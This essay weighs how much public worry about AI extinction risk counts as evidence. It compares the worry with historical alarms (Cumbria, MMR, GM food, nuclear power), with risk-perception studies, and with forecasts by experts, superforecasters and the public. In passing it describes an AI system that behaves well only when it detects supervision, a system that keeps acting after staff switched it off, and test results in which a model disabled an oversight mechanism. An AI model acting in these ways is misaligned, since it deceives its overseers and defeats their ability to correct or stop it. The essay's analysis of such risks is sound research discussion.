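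Suppose that 200 towns complain that their water is making people ill, and that ten of them are right. Anyone who reads only about those ten will conclude that residents are reliable, even though 95 percent of the complaints were wrong. Public alarm has been mistaken in many cases, and unless we count them we can't say how much a complaint should change anyone's mind. Still, even at one in twenty, the complaints would be reason enough to test the water in all 200 towns, because the tests are cheap and the harm could be serious, though not enough to conclude that the water in any one town is making people ill.

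The same selection happens within each story. People who retell the Cumbrian case usually mention the fences but not the steam from the cooling towers. To know how reliable the farmers were, we would need a list of everything they told officials in 1986, including what turned out to be wrong, and no such list exists.

### Who has comparable experience of AI

Some groups have first-hand knowledge of AI that its designers may lack. They are somewhat like the farmers or the residents of Flint, but each knows only part of the subject.

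| Who | What they are able to see | A question they could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers, who label examples and rate AI systems' answers | How much time and care goes into each rating | Is the human feedback in training any good? |
| Content moderators | What automated filters miss, and what managers do about it | Do safeguards work outside the laboratory? |
| Heavy users, such as programmers who run AI agents all day | Failures that recur in ordinary work | How reliably do current systems follow instructions? |
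| Workers who get their shifts or targets from software | Whether any manager ever overrules it | Does human oversight exist in practice? |
| Staff of AI companies | Failed tests, near misses and skipped checks | Do companies act on what they find? |

Human oversight is a good example because it is one of the main defences against losing control of AI. A delivery company might say that a manager reviews every decision its software makes to dismiss a driver. A driver who has watched a manager approve forty dismissals in an hour without opening a file would know that the review is a formality. The driver's claim is specific and first-hand, and an inspector could check it against the company's records. If drivers at many firms reported the same thing, we would have good evidence that people stop supervising a system once it usually works. That would be a reason to expect poor supervision of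 more powerful systems too.

Ordinary users are a more difficult case. Collins and Evans accept that when a large part of the public uses a technology, as with cars and computers, the users have real expertise about it. They note that companies consult their most advanced customers, known as "lead users". AI chatbots are now such a technology. But users know best how a product behaves in front of them, and the danger may lie elsewhere. An AI system that behaved well only when it detected supervision would look normal to most of its users. Like lead in the water, the fault would show up only in a test designed to find it.

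Company staff come closest to the Cumbrian farmers, since a few of them work every day with systems that the public has never seen. They also have reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements and shares in the company. Those who do speak out may have left after a quarrel. An employee's report is much stronger evidence when it names a test, a date and a result than when it expresses general alarm, because outsiders can then ask for the test results.

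Data workers and moderators have the opposite problem. They may be willing to talk, but they often work for contractors far from the engineers and may not know which of their observations would interest a safety researcher. Collins and Evans recommend translators, people who know enough about both worlds to carry information between them without distorting it. Something like this eventually happened in Cumbria. Nisbet describes farmers helping the teams that measured their sheep and discussing the readings with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and admitted what they did not know. A regulator could do the same for AI by sending someone who understands how companies train models to spend a month with the people who rate the models' answers.

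The number of such people matters less than what they report. If one American in a hundred had first-hand knowledge of a serious failure, their answers would hardly change the result of a national poll, because the other ninety-nine would answer too. A pollster looking for that knowledge would do better to survey moderators or warehouse workers separately and ask them to describe particular events.

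### Why nobody has this experience of future systems

A hill farmer knew how sheep behave behind a fence because she had kept sheep for years. Nobody has that kind of experience with an AI system that can resist every attempt to shut it down, and the claim that "AI could threaten human survival" doesn't imply anything specific that we should observe next month.

AI specialists have the same difficulty, which badly misled the experts in Cumbria. The government's scientists understood how caesium behaves in clay, but wrongly assumed that it would behave the same way in peat, which they had studied only for things like erosion. Researchers who use tests on present AI systems to predict how future ones will behave are making the same kind of assumption, and may not know which differences will matter. This is a good reason to be less confident in expert forecasts about AI, but it does not make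 the public's forecasts any better. Officials in Cumbria were too reassuring, but the same assumption could just as easily make a researcher too alarmed, if a frightening laboratory result does not carry over to future systems.

Collins and Evans distinguish sciences in which researchers can expect to settle a dispute eventually from "historical" sciences, which deal with a unique course of events that is too complicated to model accurately. Their example is climate change, which they also call "reflexive" because the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do about it. The future of AI is surely both. For such subjects they want political and social knowledge to be part of the expert discussion, since nobody can forecast the outcome without forecasting how governments and companies will act. People who know how employers behave under pressure therefore have something to add, though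 their knowledge covers only one part of a long chain of events.

They also observe that the scientists closest to a dispute are usually slower to become certain than people who hear about it from a distance, because summaries leave out the doubts. This is equally relevant to the 17 percent of Americans who call it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity and to people outside the field who say it never will.

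A person who tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned about human survival gives no one anything to investigate. If she said instead that her hospital's scheduling system kept changing patients' appointments after staff had switched it off, an engineer could check whether that was true.

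## Check how often public alarm has been wrong

The parents in Woburn who blamed the water for their children's leukaemia were probably right. In the late 1990s, some British parents noticed the first signs of autism in their children soon after a vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). They had seen the signs themselves and had as much to lose by being wrong as the Woburn parents, but the vaccine had not caused the autism. We have to count mistaken alarms like this one too when we judge how much public alarm is worth as evidence.

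### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998, the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* about 12 children with autism and bowel problems. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, parents or doctors recalled that the signs of autism had begun within two weeks of the vaccination. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that compares this scare with a more recent one, calls the study fraudulent because of its fabricated data, hand-picked cases and undisclosed financial conflicts. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010.

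Honest parents could have supplied plenty of similar stories. Suppose doctors vaccinate 500,000 children a year at about the age of one, 1 percent of these children are autistic, and their parents first notice the signs at some point in the following year, with every week equally likely. About 190 families a year will then notice the signs within two weeks of the vaccination by coincidence. Parents can see that the signs followed the vaccination, but not how often this would have happened anyway. To find that out, researchers have to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found no link between the vaccine and autism, even among children at high risk of autism.

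By then the scare had reduced vaccination. *Measles resurgence in England* reports that national MMR coverage fell below 80 percent, when the target for stopping measles from spreading was 95 percent. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* found a smaller fall in a large group of British children, from 93 percent in 1993–1998 to 87 percent in 1999–2004. A six-year average hides the worst year, which may explain some of the difference. Most parents still vaccinated their children, but even in the second study the share of unvaccinated children nearly doubled, from 7 to 13 percent.

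The *South Wales Evening Post*, a local newspaper, spent three months questioning the vaccine, and uptake in the area it served fell significantly compared with the local average, according to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*. The vaccine was the same everywhere, so the extra alarm among the newspaper's readers was not evidence about its safety.

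Measles broke out several times in England between 2000 and 2013, largely among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Many of those who fell ill in 2013 were teenagers by then. Measles has since returned on a larger scale. In January 2026 Britain lost its official measles elimination status, and CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* reported in November that the United States had lost the same status for the first time in 26 years. Munro (2026), in *The truth behind the transatlantic measles crisis*, counts over 5,400 American cases this year, the highest incidence since 1991. Wallace (2026), in *US loses measles elimination status*, blames falling vaccination rates, but these have fallen for several reasons, so we can't attribute all of the resurgence to one paper from 1998.

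British parents who refused the MMR vaccine often distrusted the people recommending it. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* lists disbelief in government information among their reasons, along with a fear that family doctors were promoting the vaccine for personal gain. They had some grounds for this. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, recall that British politicians had used selected expert predictions to reassure people about "mad cow disease". In 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Parents who doubted official statements about MMR two years later may have been applying a sensible lesson to a case where the officials were right. Distrust of AI companies could mislead Americans in the same way, even if the companies deserve it.

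### Genetically modified food

Fear of genetically modified (GM) food is a better comparison for worry about AI, because hardly anyone claims to have seen the harm. In a Pew Research Center poll, 88 percent of scientists but only 37 percent of the public said GM food was safe to eat, the widest gap on any issue in the poll.

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, then averaged the two answers on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated their own understanding of GM food and judged 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The strongest opponents scored lowest on the test and rated their own understanding highest. Within this group, people with lower scores tended to rate their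 understanding higher.

The title of the study makes the difference sound larger than it was. Scores on a test that ran from −45 to 45 fell by 1.35 points with each step up the scale of opposition, so the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points below people with no opposition. The test covered general science and some genetics, not research on whether GM food harms people. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy, and a weaker one for GM food in France and Germany. They found no significant pattern when they asked another 499 Americans similar questions about climate change. So we can't assume the people most worried about AI know the least about it.

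Other researchers disagree about the overconfidence. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who felt they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues' *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023) may explain why. They surveyed over 2,000 British adults and found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetic science were both confident in their understanding, but only the supporters' confidence was justified. Fernbach and colleagues' scale began at "no opposition", so it could not separate enthusiasts from people who didn't care. The number of enthusiasts in a survey could affect whether confidence seems to go with fear or with approval.

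In the 2019 study, 93 percent of participants reported at least some concern about GM food. In the Quinnipiac poll, 87 percent expressed at least some concern about AI and human survival, if we include those who were "not so concerned". The scales are too different for the six-point gap to be meaningful. But nearly everyone can express some concern about a product that most scientists consider safe, so a high level of worry about AI would not be surprising even if AI were safe.

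People do not fear every new technology, as the Swedes who welcomed computers in 1999 showed. And not everyone who dislikes GM food is mistaken about safety. In a follow-up by Fernbach and colleagues, 73 percent gave food safety or health as their main reason, and about a quarter objected mainly on other grounds, such as the environment or animal welfare.

### Nuclear power

The public was wrong about nuclear power's death toll but had some reason to worry about accidents. The research group Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and coal about 25, counting accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, so by these estimates a town of that size would lose about 25 people a year if it ran on coal and one person every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

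The experts who promised that accidents would be rare did less well. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, an official American study, put the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor ran. Hansen and Tickner point out that this estimate did not allow for human error. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years. The highest estimate implied one or two such accidents by then, while the lowest implied about a 1 in 60 chance of even one.

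The report's best estimate for the chance of any core melting was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one such accident, but there had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and three reactors melted at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. Still, someone in 1975 who suspected that the official estimates were too low would have been right.

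A person can therefore be right that experts underestimate the chance of an accident but wrong about how many people it will kill. Quinnipiac combined these two judgments in its question about AI. It asked about concern over a threat to human survival, without asking separately how often people might lose control of a system and what would happen next.

By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, utilities in the United States had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner attribute most of this to expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity, and only part of it to public opposition, though critics of public alarm sometimes blame it for stopping reactor construction.

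### How well people judge what kills them

We can't learn from selected stories how accurate people usually are. Causes of death are a better test, because governments count deaths from each cause. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs from 41 causes and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans. People could generally tell when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but often couldn't when the difference was smaller.

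The researchers then asked other students to estimate the number of deaths a year. These are the average answers of 39 students who had been told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Measles | 5 | 331 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

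The students ranked the causes of death in nearly the right order, but they greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Their estimates also depended on the starting figure they were given. A group told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year estimated 88 deaths from botulism, while the other group estimated 379. People's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI also changed when researchers gave them different examples to compare it with.

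Public calm is also weak evidence that something is safe, because people can overlook a real danger. Stroke killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents together, but only about one in five study participants knew that it killed more. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, yet most householders have never worried enough to test for it.

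Lichtenstein and colleagues thought newspapers were partly responsible for the errors, because they report murders and tornadoes much more than diabetes. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed their figures with those from later studies in Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the Americans in the original study overrated dramatic causes more than quiet ones. Across the three studies, people's estimates followed the number of cases they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances, not media coverage.

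This is encouraging for public judgement about familiar dangers, since people seem able to discount what they see on television, but it is little help with AI. Nobody has a relative who died when people lost control of an AI system, so people lack the kind of evidence they appear to trust most. They have to rely on the media or on reasoning, and Pachur's results do not show how well they judge risks that way. He also warns that the media may still affect how risky something *feels*, and Quinnipiac measured something closer to that feeling than to an estimate of deaths.

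### Whether experts judge risk better

Even if lay people are poor at estimating risk, experts may not be better. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts were more accurate, or even that they judged risk differently.

Most of the studies could not show that experts were more accurate, because the researchers recorded where experts and the public disagreed without checking who was right. The main exception was the study of 30 hazards in which experts ranked nuclear power twentieth. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But only 15 experts took part. The lay groups were also thinking about disasters, and nobody had made clear to them that their ratings would be judged against annual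 deaths.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, ran a fairer test by comparing students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely people are to die. Both groups ranked causes of death in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely they were. The students estimated the chance of each cause no worse than the underwriters did, though the underwriters were modestly better at judging how many times more likely one cause was than another.

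Their explanation is that people learn to judge probabilities only if they regularly find out how their earlier judgements turned out. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and their probabilities are very accurate. An underwriter may wait 20 years to find out whether a customer was a bad risk, and trainee underwriters are marked on how closely they agree with their seniors. People also have to pay attention to what they see. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up.

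Neither AI specialists nor the public get such feedback about loss of control. Rowe and Wright found that whether experts judge risks better than lay people was largely untested, not that lay people judge them just as well. Even if specialists' probability estimates are unreliable, they may know important facts about AI, such as whether a model has disabled an oversight mechanism in a test.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

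People who defend public alarm often say that false alarms are rare, and Hansen and Tickner's review seems to support them. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms or overregulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already defined a false alarm as a case where the authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not real. Only four of the 88 cases met that definition: swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American corn.

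Four false alarms in 88 cases is under 5 percent, but this doesn't show that alarms in general are right 95 percent of the time. Hansen and Tickner started with cases that somebody had disputed, so their list can't show how many alarms there were in all. And if every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30.

The review is also a poor measure of public alarm, because its count of false alarms leaves out unfounded public fears that officials resisted. The claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was among the 88 cases, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it as a false alarm, because no government had restricted the vaccine. They excluded fears about fluoride in drinking water for the same reason.

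In at least two of the four confirmed cases, the alarm started with officials or scientists, and the public was calmer than the government. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and flu researchers had several theories that predicted an epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines for the whole population. Only 40 million of about 200 million Americans were vaccinated. The vaccine led to some deaths, and the epidemic never came. The saccharin warning came from experiments in which rats developed bladder cancer. When regulators proposed a ban, many Americans protested, and Congress required a warning label instead.

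A proper base rate for public alarm would need a list of public fears compiled before the answers were known, and a matching list of technologies that people accepted without much fuss. No such list seems to exist. Even with one, researchers would need to compare how often people are alarmed by dangerous technologies and by safe ones, rather than just count the false alarms. Suppose that ten of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and that the public is alarmed by eight of the dangerous ones and 45 of the 90 safe ones. Of its 53 alarms, 45 are false, or about 85 percent. But people are alarmed by 80 percent of the dangerous technologies and only 50 percent of the safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and an alarm still raises the chance of danger from 10 to about 15 percent.

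### What sets the good alarms apart

Without a base rate, the best we can do is compare worry about AI with cases whose outcome we know.

| | Woburn water | MMR and autism | GM food | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had people seen the apparent harm themselves? | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever | No, only smaller failures |
| What did later evidence show? | More new cases than expected | No link in large studies | No sign that approved foods are less safe to eat | Small failures in tests, nothing conclusive about survival |
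| What did specialists think? | Unsure | Nearly all saw no link | Most thought it safe | Widely split |

Parents had first-hand observations in both the Woburn and MMR cases, so those observations can't show which alarm was right. The difference appeared when researchers counted new cases or compared large groups of children. Proper testing strengthens the case for a good alarm and weakens it for a bad one. The Cumbrian farmers' warning about fenced sheep passed such a test in a single experiment.

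Worry about AI is fairly well supported on this point, because researchers who looked for early signs of loss of control have found some, though only in present systems. Many specialists also share the worry, which was not true of the MMR and GM scares. In both respects it is more like fear of nuclear accidents in 1975, when no large accident had yet happened and experts' estimates differed by a factor of 100.

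In other ways, public worry about AI looks more like the bad alarms. Most people learned of the danger from the media, few can point to anything they have seen themselves, and nobody will be able to check the claim about human survival soon. We chose these features after learning how a handful of cases turned out, so another set of cases might have suggested different ones.

The test results and the split among specialists count most in favour of the worry, and a reader can learn about both without a poll. Someone who already knows about them should not count them again on hearing that 73 percent of Americans are concerned.

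## Compare the public with experts and forecasters on AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction. But people have also made many smaller predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be checked to show which groups have judged the technology best so far.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction, but it also included short-term questions on subjects such as AI tests, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. By the middle of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists working within their own field were almost equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which is like finishing 97th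 in a field of 100.

The superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts were still no more accurate than predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did no better than extending the trend.

AI advanced faster than both groups expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI results, including this one, specialists had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions,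 where predicting little change is often right, and they may have carried that habit over to AI. But both groups greatly overestimated progress in making cheap green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### A panel that answers the same questions

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI roughly once a month, asking all three groups the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

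For the public group, the researchers invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted weeks. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, and weighted the answers to match the American population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can't correct for traits it leaves out, and people who will spend half an hour forecasting AI for $8 are probably more interested and more careful than most people who answer a pollster's call. LEAP's public group is therefore likely to be better informed than Quinnipiac's.

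People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to catastrophic risk from AI, were overrepresented in the expert group. They made up 28 percent of the experts who took part, compared with 14 percent of those invited. When the researchers gave these people less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

Critics found a more serious problem in one of the questions. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, and at first it reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid one. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An expert who felt certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23, and her answer would not show how likely she thought rapid progress was. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one superforecaster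 admitted that he had answered the simpler question about probability, and others probably did the same. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less than that had no suitable option.

### What the panel expected and what happened

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of LEAP's comparisons and more in 21 percent. In the rest, the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups' forecasts overlapped considerably. A randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58 percent of the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap, because members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not consistently expect more or less progress than those who had forecast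 badly.

One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert thought the best AI system would solve 75 percent of them by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 50 percent. Twenty-three percent of experts and 6 percent of the public gave a central forecast of 90 percent or more, a score the researchers counted as "saturating" the test. These figures are the shares of people who made that forecast, not the probability they gave to saturation. An expert whose central forecast was 85 percent would not be in the 23 percent, but might still have seen a good chance of saturation.

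Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The experts' median forecast was already 19 points too low, and the public's 44 points too low, with more than four years left.

On another question the public did no worse than the experts, because both greatly underestimated AI. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, and only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040, and that the public's answers were similar. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. A proof of another,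 the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, also produced with AI.

This doesn't prove that a 10 percent forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Some panellists also chose low numbers because of the prize rules, under which at least two years must pass between publication and an award. But many doubters argued that current AI wasn't capable of producing the new concepts such problems require, and that turned out to be wrong.

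### Who was too slow

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI specialists did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months would typically have taken six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

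Todd chose which forecasts to score after he knew the outcomes. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the ranking favors his view, though he admits his own forecasts also expected progress to be too slow. His conclusion agrees with the tournament's results, which the institute scored on questions fixed in advance. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. They have been much worse at predicting AI's performance on tests than how quickly it changes the economy.

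The public has also been slow to revise its view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports repeated forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts who had answered both times, but by only 0.07 among the public. The public had started with the lowest forecast, 7.18, which is a reason to doubt that it had less to learn from the news. If people's estimates barely respond to nine months of rapid progress, they are probably weak evidence of where that progress will lead.

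### Estimates that nobody can score yet

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. These estimates depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid.

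The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent, experts 62 percent and the public 35 percent. So the public in this survey was the least alarmed of the three groups, at least about an event with a set date and threshold.

Other people's estimates differ from LEAP's partly because they are about other outcomes.

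| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, median, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models, median, 2026 | Nearly the same outcome, by 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers, median, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk, median, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
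| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Human extinction within a few decades | 25% |

Amodei's figure and the AI models' forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science gives extinction within ten years more than five times the probability that the median LEAP expert gives a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Such a catastrophe is easier to bring about than extinction, so if everyone in the table agreed about the danger, LEAP's experts would give one of the highest numbers.

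Disagreement within these groups is also wide. Answers from the 59 people who work on existential risk ran from 5 to 95 percent. In an earlier project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as "more than 10 percent" sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that such a figure isn't a measurement, since nobody has counted how often civilisations survive building advanced AI. A number is still more useful than "very concerned", because it lets us see whether someone's view has changed and whether two people really disagree.

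Experts' answers also depend on how researchers ask. IFLScience reports that AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected human-level AI sooner than a similar group had 14 months earlier, by 13 to 48 years depending on the question's wording. The public's estimate of the chance of extinction changed much more when the institute changed the format of its question, but experts' estimates may not be settled opinions either.

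One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026, but the four models' forecasts for the catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The models have probably also learned from many of the same books and websites, including the writings of people in the table, so we shouldn't treat their forecasts as neutral or count them as four more independent judgements.

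### What worries most AI researchers

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, though estimates of extinction risk can give the impression that it dominates their thinking. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Existential risk was named by 3 percent, and another 4 percent named the problem of controlling AI or aligning it with human values. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more often.

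This result is compatible with the 5 percent median from 2023. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. An open question that allows only one answer misses a respondent's other concerns, as it does in polls of the public. The survey is more than two years old, and fewer than 8 percent of the researchers invited completed it.

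The mood has probably changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy preference because of concerns about jobs or misinformation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a more direct statement by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

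### Whom to trust when experts disagree

People who know little about AI have to decide which of the better-informed people to believe. The mathematician Gowers (2026) describes being in this position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave up his research to work on AI safety and invited Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had always been more anxious about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI.

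The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote the standard account of how a novice can choose between experts in 2001. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answer in return, though this may only show who is better at debating.

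Goldman thought track records might be the most useful evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The Mathematical Olympiad question could be checked the same way, since nobody needed to understand AI to learn who won a medal. Loss of control has no such date, so the best we can do is check whether people who forecast well on other questions agree about it. In the tournament they did not agree, and the correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk was close to zero, so track records don't favour either the worried participants or the calm ones.

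In Todd's comparison, AI company leaders have the best record of predicting the speed of AI progress. They know their own plans and can see unreleased models, which helps them predict what will come out next year but doesn't make them equally good judges of whether people will be able to control those models.

Track records matter indirectly, because experts' estimates of catastrophe depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. Suppose someone accepts the LEAP median estimates of catastrophe, 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, and ignores everything in between. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, her overall estimate is 3.6 percent. If, after the past year, she thinks the chance is 50 percent, her estimate rises to 6 percent. Experts who expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did should therefore probably raise their estimates of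 risk, whatever the public thinks, unless they have also learned something reassuring about safety.

### Who enters the field and who pays

People choose their profession partly because of what they already believe. Most theologians believed in God before they studied theology, so a poll of theologians is weak evidence that God exists. Many people work on existential risk because they were already worried about it, and their median of 25 percent would probably be high even if the danger were small. Selection affects ordinary AI researchers in the other direction, since few people spend years building something they expect to do harm. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

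A specialist who entered the field unconcerned and became worried because of what she learned there provides better evidence about AI risk than one who entered because she was already worried. The same is true of a safety researcher who has become less worried. Polls of experts seldom distinguish people whose views changed in these ways from other respondents.

LEAP compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. This somewhat reduces the concern about selection, because we would expect the groups to disagree more if people's fields shaped their forecasts. However, the comparisons were about the speed of progress, and people who agree about that can still disagree about the danger.

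O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a financial or political stake in it. This applies to company leaders, but also to safety researchers, whose grants depend on donors taking the danger seriously, and to university scientists who need AI to look promising. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work. Nearly everyone who knows the subject has some stake in it, so we can't ignore them all. We can give less weight to claims that serve the speaker's interests and more to claims that others have been able to check.

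### Which discipline is expert on loss of control

Goldman's test of credentials assumes that we know which credentials are relevant. No single field covers every question about loss of control. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether AI could become capable of escaping human control. Safety researchers study whether it would tend to do so. People who study organisations are the ones to ask whether a bank, an army or an electricity company would hand over too much control to AI, and whether it could still take that control back.

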